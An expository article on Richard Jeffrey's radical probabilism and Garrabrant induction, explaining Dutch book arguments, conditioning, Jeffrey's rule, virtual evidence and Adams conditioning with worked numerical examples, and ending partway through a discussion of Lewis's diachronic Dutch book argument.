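# Radical Probabilism and Garrabrant Induction: Rational Belief Without a Fixed Prior

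## Beliefs as probabilities and the role of the prior

Radical probabilism and Garrabrant induction are two accounts of how a rational agent may change its degrees of belief. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed radical probabilism, apparently starting in the 1950s. Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, dates from 2016 and is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them by computation. Both depart from the textbook Bayesian picture, in which an agent starts with a set of probabilities and changes them only when it observes some fact, which it then holds as certain.

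The textbook account of updating, in which a person learns a fact for certain and revises their beliefs accordingly, fits some ordinary cases badly. For example, a coin lands on a table at the far end of a dark room, and an observer glimpses it and becomes about 80% confident that it shows heads. The glimpse changed the observer's opinion, but the observer would struggle to name any fact, learned for certain, that explains why their confidence is 80% rather than 70% or 90%.

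The other case comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). Someone who knows every line of a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, but has not run it, can be unsure of the output. They can become less unsure just by thinking, without observing anything new, whereas no amount of thinking will reveal how an unseen coin toss landed. Garrabrant and colleagues call uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the program logical.

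### Credences and betting prices

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that a proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Jeffrey's *Preface* (2012) to *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* explains credences in terms of betting odds. Someone who puts the probability of rain at 70% would bet on rain at odds of 7:3 and would think any other odds unfairly favored one side.

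Most Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is negative.
- A tautology has credence 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Credences that obey the probability axioms are called coherent. The axioms imply that the credences in A and not-A add up to 1.

The usual argument for coherence treats credences as betting prices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. Suppose the agent therefore regards $75 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 as a fair price for one that pays $100 if A is false. Buying both costs $105, but exactly one will pay, so the agent loses $5 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at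 the agent's credences, that together guarantee a loss. If the two credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee the agent a loss by buying the tickets from the agent instead of selling them.

Any violation of the axioms makes a Dutch book possible. The converse matters just as much, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if coherent agents were equally vulnerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

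The argument does not show that incoherent people lose money. They can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give them a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used that symmetry to build a mock "Czech Book" argument for being incoherent. He also showed that it fails if agents accept bets that favour them as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent agent can then make guaranteed gains too, for example by buying both tickets at $40 each, but only an incoherent agent is open to a guaranteed loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading the money matters less. The inconsistency is that the agent has priced the two tickets at $105 together, although they are worth $100 in every possible case.

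### Conditioning on evidence

Agents also have credences on a supposition. The ratio formula defines the credence in H given E, for any E with credence above 0:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before learning the evidence in question. Conditioning is the rule that when the agent learns E, its new credence in each proposition H should equal its old credence in H given E. If P is the prior and Q is the new assignment, then Q(H) = P(H | E). The agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to 0 and multiplies its other credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1, which keeps the ratios between them the same.

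An urn example in Jeffrey's textbook chapter *Probability* shows the arithmetic. A ball comes from one of two urns, and the agent has credence 1/3 that it came from urn 1 and 2/3 that it came from urn 2. Three quarters of the balls in urn 1 and half of the balls in urn 2 are black. The ball turns out to be black.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Urn 1, black | 1/4 | 3/7 |
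| Urn 1, not black | 1/12 | 0 |
| Urn 2, black | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| Urn 2, not black | 1/3 | 0 |

The two black rows add up to 7/12 beforehand, so the agent divides each by 7/12. Its credence in urn 1 rises from about 0.33 to about 0.43.

Suppose the ball goes back and a second draw from the same urn is also black. Conditioning again, starting from 3/7 and 4/7, gives 9/17 for urn 1. An agent who went back to the original prior and conditioned once on "two black balls in two draws" would also get 9/17. In general, if an agent conditions on E1 and then on E2, the factor P(E1) cancels and its final credence in H is P(H | E1 and E2), so neither the order of the observations nor the number of steps affects the result.

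If an agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning, its credence in any proposition at any time is fully determined by its prior and its total evidence so far. On its first day, it could in principle write out a table of what it will believe after every possible sequence of observations. Later thinking could at most help the agent look up an entry in the table, not change it.

So the prior strongly affects how people respond to evidence, including whether the evidence raises or lowers a credence. Suppose three people are about to watch two draws from an urn of ten balls, and each has credence 0.5 that the second ball will be green. The first person, an example from *Probability*, thinks it equally likely that three or seven of the balls are green, and knows that each ball goes back after the draw. Her credence that both draws are green is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29, so after seeing a green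 ball on the first draw, her credence in a second rises to 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. The second person is sure that exactly five balls are green and that balls go back, so his credence stays at 0.5. The third is sure that exactly five are green and that balls do not go back, so hers drops to 4/9. All three are coherent and conditioned correctly on the same evidence.

Bayesians disagree about which priors are reasonable, a question known as the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

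Conditioning also makes certainty permanent. A proposition with credence 0 or 1 keeps that credence whatever the agent learns. Conditioning on an observation raises its credence to 1, so the agent can never later doubt that it observed correctly.

### Why change needs its own rule

The rule of conditioning does not follow from the ratio formula, which defines P(H | E) as a quotient of two credences that the agent holds today. The axioms constrain the agent's credences on each day, but no axiom relates one day's credences to another's. If the agent in the urn example had seen the black ball and moved to credence 0.9 in urn 1, its credences would have been coherent both before and after the draw. Something may well be wrong with that agent, but it has not broken an axiom of probability. Philosophers have defended conditioning with a further betting argument, in which the bookmaker places bets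 at different times, and that argument has assumptions of its own.

Jeffrey's chapter splits the extra rule into two conditions that together are equivalent to conditioning. Certainty requires that Q(E) = 1. Rigidity requires that credences conditional on E stay the same through the change, so Q(H | E) = P(H | E) for every H. If both hold, Q(H) equals Q(H | E) because Q(E) = 1, and Q(H | E) equals P(H | E) by rigidity. Conversely, substituting E for H in the rule of conditioning gives Q(E) = 1, and rigidity then follows by the ratio formula.

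Rigidity can fail even when the evidence is certain, as Jeffrey's jelly bean example shows. Someone draws a bean from a bag, knowing that half of the green beans are lime and half are mint, so P(mint | green) = 1/2. The bean is certainly green, but it is a particular shade of green, and the person knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Their new credence in mint should be 2/3. If they had instead learned the color from a reliable telegram containing only the word "green", 1/2 would have been right.

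Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, makes a similar point with two coins that are hard to tell apart. A spectator learns that at least one of them landed heads. If the spectator learns this from a sign in front of a closed curtain, their credence that both landed heads should rise from 1/4 to 1/3, as conditioning requires. If the spectator instead sees one coin land heads, without knowing which one it is, while the other is still in the air behind the curtain, their credence should be 1/2.

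A defender of conditioning can naturally reply that the agent conditioned on too little. The person with the jelly bean learned the shade as well as the colour, and the spectator learned how the news arrived. If E includes these facts, conditioning gives the right numbers again. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but doubts that it helps the person doing the updating much. After the fact, one can nearly always find some E that would have produced the change. The reply works well for an agent that already had credences about each shade of green and what it would indicate, but it is much weaker for an agent that had no such propositions beforehand, as seems true of the observer in the dark room.

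### The five assumptions

Jeffrey's name for the textbook view, that every rational change of credence is conditioning on something learned with certainty, is dogmatic probabilism. Abram Demski, in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), separates it into five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent may have different credences at different times.
2. Static coherence: at any one time, its credences obey the axioms of probability.
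3. Empiricism: its only reasons for changing credences are observations, meaning propositions that it learns.
4. Certainty of observations: once the agent has learned an observation, its credence in it is 1.
5. Rigidity: when the agent observes E, its credences conditional on E stay the same.

Demski calls static coherence "Static Rationality" and certainty of observations "Dogmatism of Perception". By the proof above, even without empiricism, the other assumptions imply that any change of credence on observing E is conditioning on E. Empiricism adds that credences change only in response to observations.

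Jeffrey keeps dynamic belief and static coherence but no longer requires certainty of observations, rigidity or empiricism. In their place he requires only that the agent not be open to a Dutch book, which is stricter than it sounds. An agent may still be certain of some observations and condition on them, so conditioning remains as a special case. For this reason Demski thinks that giving up certainty is the less interesting part of the view. Jeffrey's own rule for uncertain evidence, such as the glimpse of the coin, gives up certainty but keeps rigidity, and it only modestly extends conditioning. The larger break comes from giving up rigidity and empiricism, since an agent may then change its mind, as in the example of the program, without having learned any proposition that explains the change.

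Garrabrant induction also relaxes static coherence. A Garrabrant inductor is a computable sequence of prices for sentences, with one set of prices for each day, that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. A price of 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true represents a credence of 0.5. The prices are coherent in the limit of infinite time but only approximately coherent at any finite time. Full coherence would be a strange requirement for such an agent. Under the stricter versions of the second axiom, which cover every logical or necessary truth, the agent would need credence 1 in the correct answer about the digit of pi before working it out.

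Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that the same program outputs 1 on input 7. A reasoner could have credence 1 in both claims until the program finished, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. A good reasoner would notice much sooner that the claims exclude each other, and would keep its two credences to a sum of at most 1 even while it had no idea which claim, if either, was true. Garrabrant inductors learn to respect such relations before they can settle the claims themselves. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its convergence bounds as poor, so on a given day the prices of two incompatible sentences may still add up to more than a dollar.

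## Jeffrey's radical probabilism and uncertain evidence

The demand that evidence be certain rests on an old regress argument. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis claimed in 1946 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. In his view, a statement is probable only in relation to evidence. If the evidence is only probable, it needs further evidence, and unless the chain ends in something certain, nothing in it has any support. Lewis thought the chain ends in reports of how things look, sound or feel to a person at the moment.

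Jeffrey traces radical probabilism to his "teenage logical positivism" in his *Curriculum Vitae*. Logical positivism tried to ground all factual knowledge in observation, and his enthusiasm for it led him to a master's degree with Rudolf Carnap at Chicago and later a doctorate with Carl Hempel at Princeton. His 1968 paper "Probable Knowledge" proposed using the concept of belief where philosophers had used the concept of knowledge. Brian Skyrms, in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*, describes this view as a form of fallibilism in which degrees of belief are what matter and can rarely plausibly reach certainty.

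This undercuts the first step of Lewis's regress. A credence of 0.8 in rain is a state a person is in. A glance at the sky may have caused it, but the person does not need to derive it from another statement for it to count as a credence. Jeffrey's slogan was "probabilities all the way down", after the story in which the world stands on an endless stack of turtles.

Lewis could fall back on a claim about justification, since the fact that a glance caused a probability of 0.8 does not explain why 0.8 is a better response to that sky than 0.3. Jeffrey conceded much of this. Introducing an online draft of his last book, Jeffrey (1999) treats the probability calculus as a logic, which can expose inconsistencies in a set of opinions but cannot determine which consistent opinions are reasonable. People judge that by standards they have built up from experience with methods that worked or failed.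 A common objection is that it is inconsistent to call probabilities subjective and also call some probabilistic judgments better than others. Lyle Zynda, in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, counts this among the main challenges to Jeffrey and argues that Jeffrey's view can meet it.

### A cloth in dim light

In Jeffrey's best-known example, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, though it might be blue or, much less probably, violet. The person's credences in green, blue and violet were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before looking, and are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 afterwards.

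A classical Bayesian has to find a proposition E that the person learned for certain and that accounts for these numbers. Jeffrey doubted that such a proposition must exist. "The cloth looked green, or possibly blue, or conceivably violet" is too vague, since it would fit many other sets of credences equally well. He thought the best available description of the experience might be that it left the person with credences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

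Demski's *Radical Probabilism* makes this point with an invented dialogue about a cloth that a person comes to think is red with credence 0.8. The classical Bayesian suggests one candidate after another for E, the evidence the person learned with certainty. The person cannot be certain of having looked at a cloth, since it might have been something else. They can perhaps be certain of having had some experience, but that does not explain why they favor red. The light that struck the retina would explain it, but the person has no detailed knowledge of that light or of how individual cells in the eye responded. The retina also processes its signals before sending them on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual areas of the brain process them again. So no candidate is both known with certainty and informative enough to explain the person's credence.

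In the dialogue, the character Jeffrey accuses his opponent of "inner-outer hocus pocus", a phrase the real Jeffrey used for the assumption that perception has a clean line between an external signal and an observed fact. Human biology makes that line hard to draw, but this does not prove that every rational agent must lack one, and the classical Bayesian in the dialogue objects that Jeffrey is describing a human weakness. But a theory of rational belief should cover agents with uncertain observations, whatever the source of the uncertainty, unless someone can show that such agents are irrational.

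### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose an observation changes a person's credence in "the cloth is green" without making it 1. The person then has to update every other credence that depends on the colour, such as the credence that the cloth will match a coat. Jeffrey's rule, also called Jeffrey updating or probability kinematics, is a method for doing this.

Let D1, D2, ..., Dn be a partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The old credences are P and the new ones are Q. The observation fixes new values Q(D1), ..., Q(Dn) that add up to 1. Any coherent Q satisfies the law of total probability:

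Q(H) = Q(H | D1)Q(D1) + Q(H | D2)Q(D2) + ... + Q(H | Dn)Q(Dn)

Now assume rigidity for every cell of the partition, so that Q(H | Di) = P(H | Di) for each i. Substituting gives Jeffrey's rule:

Q(H) = P(H | D1)Q(D1) + P(H | D2)Q(D2) + ... + P(H | Dn)Q(Dn)

The new credence in H is an average of the credences the agent would have reached by conditioning on each cell, weighted by the agent's new credence in that cell. If one cell gets credence 1, the other terms vanish and the rule reduces to conditioning on that cell.

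Jeffrey's textbook chapter *Probability* applies the rule to a pathologist who examines tissue from a pancreatic tumor under a microscope. She is sure that exactly one of three diagnoses is correct, but the examination leaves her uncertain which.

| Diagnosis | Credence after the examination | Credence in five-year survival, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Islet cell carcinoma | 1/3 | 0.4 |
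| Ductal cell carcinoma | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| Benign tumor | 1/2 | 0.9 |

Her credence that the patient will survive five years should be 0.4/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.9/2, or about 0.683.

The calculation depends on rigidity. If the slide also showed how far the disease had advanced, her credence in survival given a particular diagnosis might change too, which would make 0.683 wrong. *Probability* gives an equivalent test that is often easier to apply. Rigidity holds for a cell if the update doesn't change the odds between any two possibilities inside it. The agent then multiplies its credence in every possibility inside Di by the same number, Q(Di)/P(Di).

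Jeffrey did not present his rule as a universal law of learning. The rule still requires rigidity, and Richard Bradley points out in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* that Jeffrey denied that rigidity holds in general. Jeffrey therefore expected the rule to fail in some cases.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian, dismissed Jeffrey's rule as "ad hockery". This is unfair to the formula, which follows from coherence and rigidity in one line. It also follows from a version of maximum entropy, a principle that Jaynes himself championed. In this version, an agent should adopt the credences that satisfy its new constraints and are closest to its old credences, by a standard measure of the distance between probability assignments. When the constraints are new credences for the cells of a partition, the result is exactly Jeffrey's rule. The criticism has more force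 against the inputs, because the rule does not determine whether the pathologist's credences after looking through the microscope should have been 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 or three quite different numbers.

### When the order of updates matters

An agent that conditions on two propositions ends up with the same credences whichever it conditions on first. With Jeffrey updates, the order can matter, as an example from Demski shows. An agent has 50% credence in each of A and B and thinks they are somewhat likely to be true or false together. One observation moves its credence in B to 60%, and another moves its credence in A to 60%.

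| | At the start | B to 60%, then A to 60% | A to 60%, then B to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| B but not A | 20% | 20% | 18.5% |
| A but not B | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% |

In the first sequence, moving B to 60% changes the four figures to 36, 24, 16 and 24. This also raises the credence in A to 52%, because A and B tend to go together. The agent then moves A to 60% by multiplying the figures for the two possibilities in which A is true by 60/52 and the other two by 40/48, which raises B to about 61.5%. In the reverse order, the agent ends with 60% in B and about 61.5% in A.

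Suppose instead that both observations concern the same proposition, B. An agent that moves B to 60% and then to 70% ends at 70%, but if it makes the moves in the opposite order, it ends at 60%. The last update on a partition overrides the earlier ones.

Whether this is a defect depends on what "the same observation" means. If an input to Jeffrey's rule is the agent's all-things-considered judgment, it should reflect everything the agent saw earlier, so the latest judgment should override earlier ones. Raising A from 50% to 60% also takes stronger evidence than raising it from 52% to 60%, because the first multiplies the odds on A by 3/2 and the second by 18/13, or about 1.38. The two columns of results therefore do not show the same evidence arriving in different orders.

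In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed that two Jeffrey updates commute if and only if neither changes the credences in the cells of the other's partition. In the example, the update on B changes the credence in A by two percentage points, so the order matters. Diaconis and Zabell did not consider this lack of commutativity a real problem for the rule. Others wanted to describe the input so that the same evidence would have the same effect whenever it arrived. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed in 1978 that the input is how strongly an experience pushes a credence up or down, rather than the resulting credence. Carl Wagner later showed more generally that Jeffrey updates commute if each multiplies the odds by the same factors in either order.

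Demski says that Jeffrey came to regard this order-dependence as a bug, though he tolerated it in some circumstances, and that it led him to favor updating on likelihood ratios.

### Virtual evidence

In ordinary conditioning, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Virtual evidence uses the same multiplication but requires only a likelihood ratio for the cells of a partition, not a proposition that states the evidence. The agent multiplies its credence in each cell by the corresponding number in the ratio, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Only the ratio matters, so 60:40 and 3:2 have the same effect.

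In the example, a 60:40 ratio in favor of B again produces 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%, since B started at 50%. Applying a 60:40 ratio in favor of A then gives about 43% for A and B together and about 19% for each of the other three possibilities. Applying the ratios in the reverse order gives the same result because multiplication does not depend on order. The credences in A and in B each end at about 62%.

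Any single virtual-evidence update has the same effect as some Jeffrey update on the same partition, and the converse holds unless credences of 0 prevent it. Dividing each cell's new credence by its old one gives the ratio that corresponds to a given Jeffrey update. Jeffrey (1993), in *From Logical Empiricism to Radical Probabilism*, calls this the relevance quotient and notes that it does for probabilities what the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, does for odds. Jeffrey's rule requires the agent to specify the new credences, while virtual evidence requires the agent to specify how much the experience should change the old ones.

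This makes virtual evidence well suited to taking advice. Jeffrey (2004), in *Probability Dynamics; Collaboration*, applies his generalized updating to learning from other people's changes of mind. In an example of Demski's, someone wants to know whether an ancient artefact came from Earth. A metallurgist reports that her test results would be 80% likely if the metal were terrestrial and 20% likely if it were not, a ratio of 4:1. An anthropologist judges from the style that the object is half as likely to be terrestrial as alien, which the enquirer treats as a ratio of 1:2. Multiplied together, the ratios give 2:1, so an enquirer who started at 3:1 in favor of Earth moves to 6:1 without knowing what either expert saw. If the experts had reported only their final credences, the enquirer could not have separated the new findings from the experts' prior beliefs. This matters most for the metallurgist,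 who knows a lot about metals but probably little about artefacts.

The multiplication is legitimate only if the two reports are independent. Independence between ordinary propositions is defined in terms of probabilities, but that definition doesn't apply to virtual evidence because the agent doesn't assign the evidence a probability. Demski admits that the notion is murky here. In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Garber objected that under Field's proposal, repeated glances at the same object would compound. If each look at the cloth counts as a fresh 4:1 push towards red, three looks take a credence of 50% to over 98%, even though the second and third may have added almost no information. An agent using Jeffrey's rule would stay at 80%. To make updates commutative, the agent must therefore judge how much of each experience is new, without help from the probability calculus.

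Demski says classical Bayesians cannot adopt the method as it stands, because they define conditional credences by the ratio formula, which requires a credence in the evidence. An agent that uses virtual evidence has a likelihood for something without having a credence in it, so it has to treat Bayes' theorem as more basic than the ratio formula.

### When rigidity fails

The computer scientist Judea Pearl strongly preferred virtual evidence in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). In Demski's summary, Pearl argues that people can tell more easily whether a virtual-evidence update is appropriate than whether rigidity holds. Pearl also gave an example in which rigidity fails, where naively applying Jeffrey's rule produces nonsense but virtual evidence produces the right answer.

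The problem also arises with the cloth. Suppose the observer starts with credence 50% that the cloth is red and 10% that the lamp gives a reddish light, and treats the two as independent. A red cloth looks red 90% of the time in either light. A cloth of another colour looks red 90% of the time in reddish light but 15% of the time in ordinary light. The observer looks at the cloth, and it looks red.

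| | Before the glimpse | Correct credence afterwards | Jeffrey's rule applied to "red" and "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cloth, reddish light | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Red cloth, ordinary light | 45% | 72% | 72% |
| Other cloth, reddish light | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Other cloth, ordinary light | 45% | 12% | 18% |

Both methods give 80% for red, but they differ on the lamp. If the cloth is not red, a reddish lamp is a good candidate for why it looked red. The credence in reddish light given that the cloth is not red should therefore rise from 10% to 40%, but rigidity keeps it at 10%.

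The mistake matters if the observer is later told that the lamp was reddish. The correct credence in red then falls back to 50%, because a cloth of any colour would have looked red in that light, but the observer who applied Jeffrey's rule stays at 80%. This happens whatever the exact numbers are. If the credence in reddish light is the same whether or not the cloth is red, and an update leaves both conditional credences unchanged, then the two propositions are still independent after the update. Learning about the lamp therefore can't change the observer's credence in red, so the observer can never discover that the lamp misled them.

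Virtual evidence gives the right figures if the observer assigns likelihoods to all four possibilities, in the ratio 6:6:6:1. If the observer assigns likelihoods only to "red" and "not red", in the ratio 4:1, it goes wrong in the same way as Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule also works if the observer uses the four-way partition and can supply the new credences of 8, 72, 8 and 12 percent. The advantage of Pearl's method is that it prompts the observer to ask what besides the colour would affect how the cloth looks, which people can often answer. Few people could say directly what their new credence in "other cloth, reddish light" should be.

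Jonathan Weisberg turned this kind of case into a dilemma in 2009. How strongly a glimpse supports "red" depends on what the observer already believes about the light. If the observer gives each glimpse a fixed strength, updates commute, but beliefs about the light can no longer affect how much the glimpse counts. If the strength varies with those beliefs, a glimpse will have a different strength after news about the lamp than before it, and a fixed list of inputs no longer describes what the observer has learned. A finer partition helps only with sources of error that the observer anticipated.

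### Conditioning on the signal

The correct column of the lamp table comes from ordinary conditioning. The observer learned with certainty that the cloth looked red to them, and had suitable likelihoods for that proposition. A classical Bayesian would therefore say that uncertain evidence arises from trying to update on the wrong proposition. On this view, the observer never learned "the cloth is red", so they should have updated on "I received this signal", using likelihoods that account for bad light, tired eyes and other sources of error.

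This reply is strong when an agent has a good model of its senses. The model makes the likelihoods explicit, so other people can criticize them, and it handles later news about the lamp without special treatment. A radical probabilist has no reason to object to using the model in such cases.

As a claim about all rational learning, however, this reply has the same limit as the similar reply about the jelly bean. It works only for an agent that already had the right propositions. The agent would need a proposition for every signal it might receive, fine-grained enough to distinguish a glimpse that warrants 80% confidence from one that warrants 70%. It would also need credences about how probable each signal would be under every relevant condition of the world and of its own senses.

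Certainty about the signal also requires an assumption about the agent's sensitivity. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a 2023 paper by Isaacs and Russell, says that the standard picture assumes a perfectly sensitive agent, who is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false. This assumption remains when E describes the retina or the mind instead of the cloth. The agent must then be perfectly sensitive to some inner state, which may be more plausible than perfect sensitivity to the cloth but needs its own argument.

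Jeffrey's position also leaves unexplained how an agent turns whatever reaches it into a number such as 80%, if nothing marks the boundary between a signal and an observation. Demski says that Jeffrey does not really solve the boundary problem and only offers an abstraction that fits the facts better. He compares the picture to a particle suspended in a fluid. Jeffrey described how the particle may move, but the fluid that pushes it "remains a mystery".

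Classical Bayesianism has a similar gap. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology divides learning into two stages. First, the agent's credence in E jumps to 1, which is not an inference. Then the agent infers its other credences by conditioning on E. Jeffrey allows the first jump to stop short of 1, but probability theory does not explain why the jump happened on either account. The classical account at least confines the unexplained part to propositions about what the agent observed, which are usually less controversial than "the cloth is red with probability 0.8".

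### Adams conditioning

Some changes of mind start with a conditional credence rather than a credence in a plain proposition. Bradley introduced a rule for them, which he called Adams conditioning. Suppose that experience changes the credence in B given A to a new value r. It leaves the credence in A alone, along with all credences conditional on "A and B", on "A but not B" and on "not A". The new credence in any H is then:

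Q(H) = P(H | A and B) · r · P(A) + P(H | A but not B) · (1 − r) · P(A) + P(H | not A) · P(not A)

A puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the rule. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in an area that is half Blue territory and half Red. Each half consists of a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives each of the four areas a credence of 1/4. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in its headquarters area. Under Adams conditioning, her credence in Blue territory stays at 1/2, and her credences in the Red headquarters area and the second Red area become 3/8 and 1/8. Many people find this answer natural, since the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in. Jaynes's principle of minimal change instead raises her credence in Blue territory to about 0.53, which is hard to justify as a response to what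 she heard.

The update violates rigidity for the partition into Red and Blue, because her credences given Red have changed. One can still describe it as a Jeffrey update on the three cells "Red headquarters", "Red second area" and "Blue", with new credences 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. But she could only know those numbers after deciding that her credence in Blue should stay the same, and Adams conditioning supplies that decision.

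Bradley did not think this list of rules was complete. Demski reports that he gave an example in which conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and Adams conditioning all seem to give the wrong result. A simple case shows how Adams conditioning, at least, can fail. Suppose a detective has credence 0.5 that the gardener committed a burglary. Her credence that the burglar used the back gate is only 0.05, because she is nearly sure it was locked, and she treats the burglar's identity and the use of the gate as independent. She then learns that the gardener, if he did it, almost certainly used the back gate. If she sets that conditional credence to 0.95 and applies Adams conditioning, her credence in the gardener's guilt stays at 0.5 and her credence in the back gate rises to 0.5. She should surely trust what she knows about the lock and begin to doubt that the gardener did it. If she keeps her credence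 in the gate at 0.05, her credence in his guilt can be no higher than about 0.053.

Judy Benjamin and the detective both received a conditional with a probability attached, but they should respond differently because the detective has a firm opinion about the gate. The form of the message doesn't show which credences should stay fixed, so the agent has to judge that from everything else it believes before it can apply any of the rules.

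### Fluid updates

All three rules require the agent to hold some conditional credences fixed. Demski calls a change in credences a fluid update if it does not satisfy rigidity and the agent did not plan it in advance. He contrasts a person who has already decided that she would conclude she was hallucinating if a UFO landed in the yard and little green men came out with a person who does not know what he would think if he saw a convincing proof that P = NP, a conjecture in computer science that most experts believe is false. The second person would have to consider the proof carefully. The betting argument for rigidity applies only to people like the first, who know how they will update.

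Demski also gives more everyday examples. A forecaster who is about to say 90% remembers having been overconfident in similar situations and says 80% instead. A scientist notices a run of surprising results and begins to distrust a hypothesis, although it still predicts the data better than any alternative she can think of. She shifts some of her confidence to "something I have not thought of", even though that possibility has predicted nothing. A classical Bayesian could try to represent both cases by adding propositions about the agent's own reliability and assuming the agent had credences in them all along. That may work for a forecaster who keeps careful records. But the scientist would need to know how likely her results would be if the truth were something she has never considered, and it is hard to see how she could.

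Any change of credence formally counts as a Jeffrey update if the partition is fine enough, provided that no credence rises from 0. If each cell is a complete possibility, it settles every question, so credences conditional on a cell are all 0 or 1 and cannot change. The agent then has to supply its new credence in every possibility as an input. The rule can therefore describe how the forecaster and the scientist change their credences, but it can't help them work out what the new credences should be.

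The classical Bayesian in Demski's dialogue objects that epistemology should guide people in forming beliefs, so it should provide a formula for updating. But any formula is predictable, and a predictable update has to be rigid. Demski has Jeffrey reply that a theory can offer useful advice without providing a formula, and that people often cannot explain why they changed their minds. Demski finds a better reply in the case of an agent that reaches better conclusions by thinking for longer, which does not seem to have motivated Jeffrey. Such an agent may know every step of the exact procedure it follows and still be unable to predict its next credence without doing the computation.

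## What consistency over time still requires

An agent that cannot predict its next credence can still have opinions about it. For example, it may think that its credence in some claim will probably rise. Betting arguments constrain these opinions, even if the agent follows no fixed rule for updating. These arguments developed from one with a stronger conclusion, that every rational agent conditions on its evidence.

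### David Lewis's argument for conditioning

The philosopher David Lewis, who is not the C. I. Lewis of the regress argument, devised this argument, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E, and its credence in H given E is 0.6. Tomorrow it will find out whether E is true. If E is true, conditioning would set its credence in H to 0.6, but the agent plans to adopt 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this plan offers three bets:

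- Today, the agent sells a ticket for $0.60. The ticket pays $1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if only E is true, and refunds the $0.60 if E is false.
- Today, the agent buys a ticket for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if E is true.
- Tomorrow, if E is true, the agent buys a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if H is true.

Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time. The first ticket, for example, is worth 0.3 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.60. The agent's gains and losses are:

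| | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | −$0.40 | +$0.10 | +$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| E but not H | +$0.60 | +$0.10 | −$0.80 | −$0.10 |
| Not E | $0 | −$0.10 | no bet | −$0.10 |

If E is true, the agent has sold a bet on H for 60 cents and bought it back for 80. The second bet shifts part of that loss to the case where E is false, so the agent loses either way. If the agent had planned to adopt a credence below 0.6, the bookmaker would take the opposite side of every trade.

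An agent that plans to condition is safe from such a book. All its later bets will be fair by its present conditional credences, so any package of bets has an expected value of zero today and therefore cannot lose money in every case.

The argument has five premises:

1. The agent treats its credences as fair prices, both today and tomorrow, and accepts any combination of bets at those prices.
2. It will learn, with certainty, exactly one proposition from a list that it can write out today. Here the list is E and not-E.
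3. It has a rule that fixes its new credences in each case.
4. The bookmaker knows the rule when placing today's bets.
5. If an agent is open to a sure loss of this kind, something is wrong with its beliefs or with its plan for changing them.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objected to the first premise on the grounds that an agent that looks ahead will see the loss coming and refuse the early bets. Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, replied that the case for conditioning survives even under a stricter standard for dynamic Dutch books. The example above suggests why. An agent that refuses the first two bets will still pay $0.80 for the third if E turns out to be true, although by its present credences that ticket will then be worth only $0.60. Refusing the early bets therefore still leaves it with an expected loss of $0.10, and a bribe of one cent would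 be enough to make it accept them.

Radical probabilists reject the fourth premise. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that there is no Dutch book if the agent only announces its prices day by day. A bookmaker who learns tomorrow that the agent values H at 0.8 can no longer buy at 0.6. If he buys today without knowing the plan, he will lose money if the agent's credence falls to 0.4 instead.

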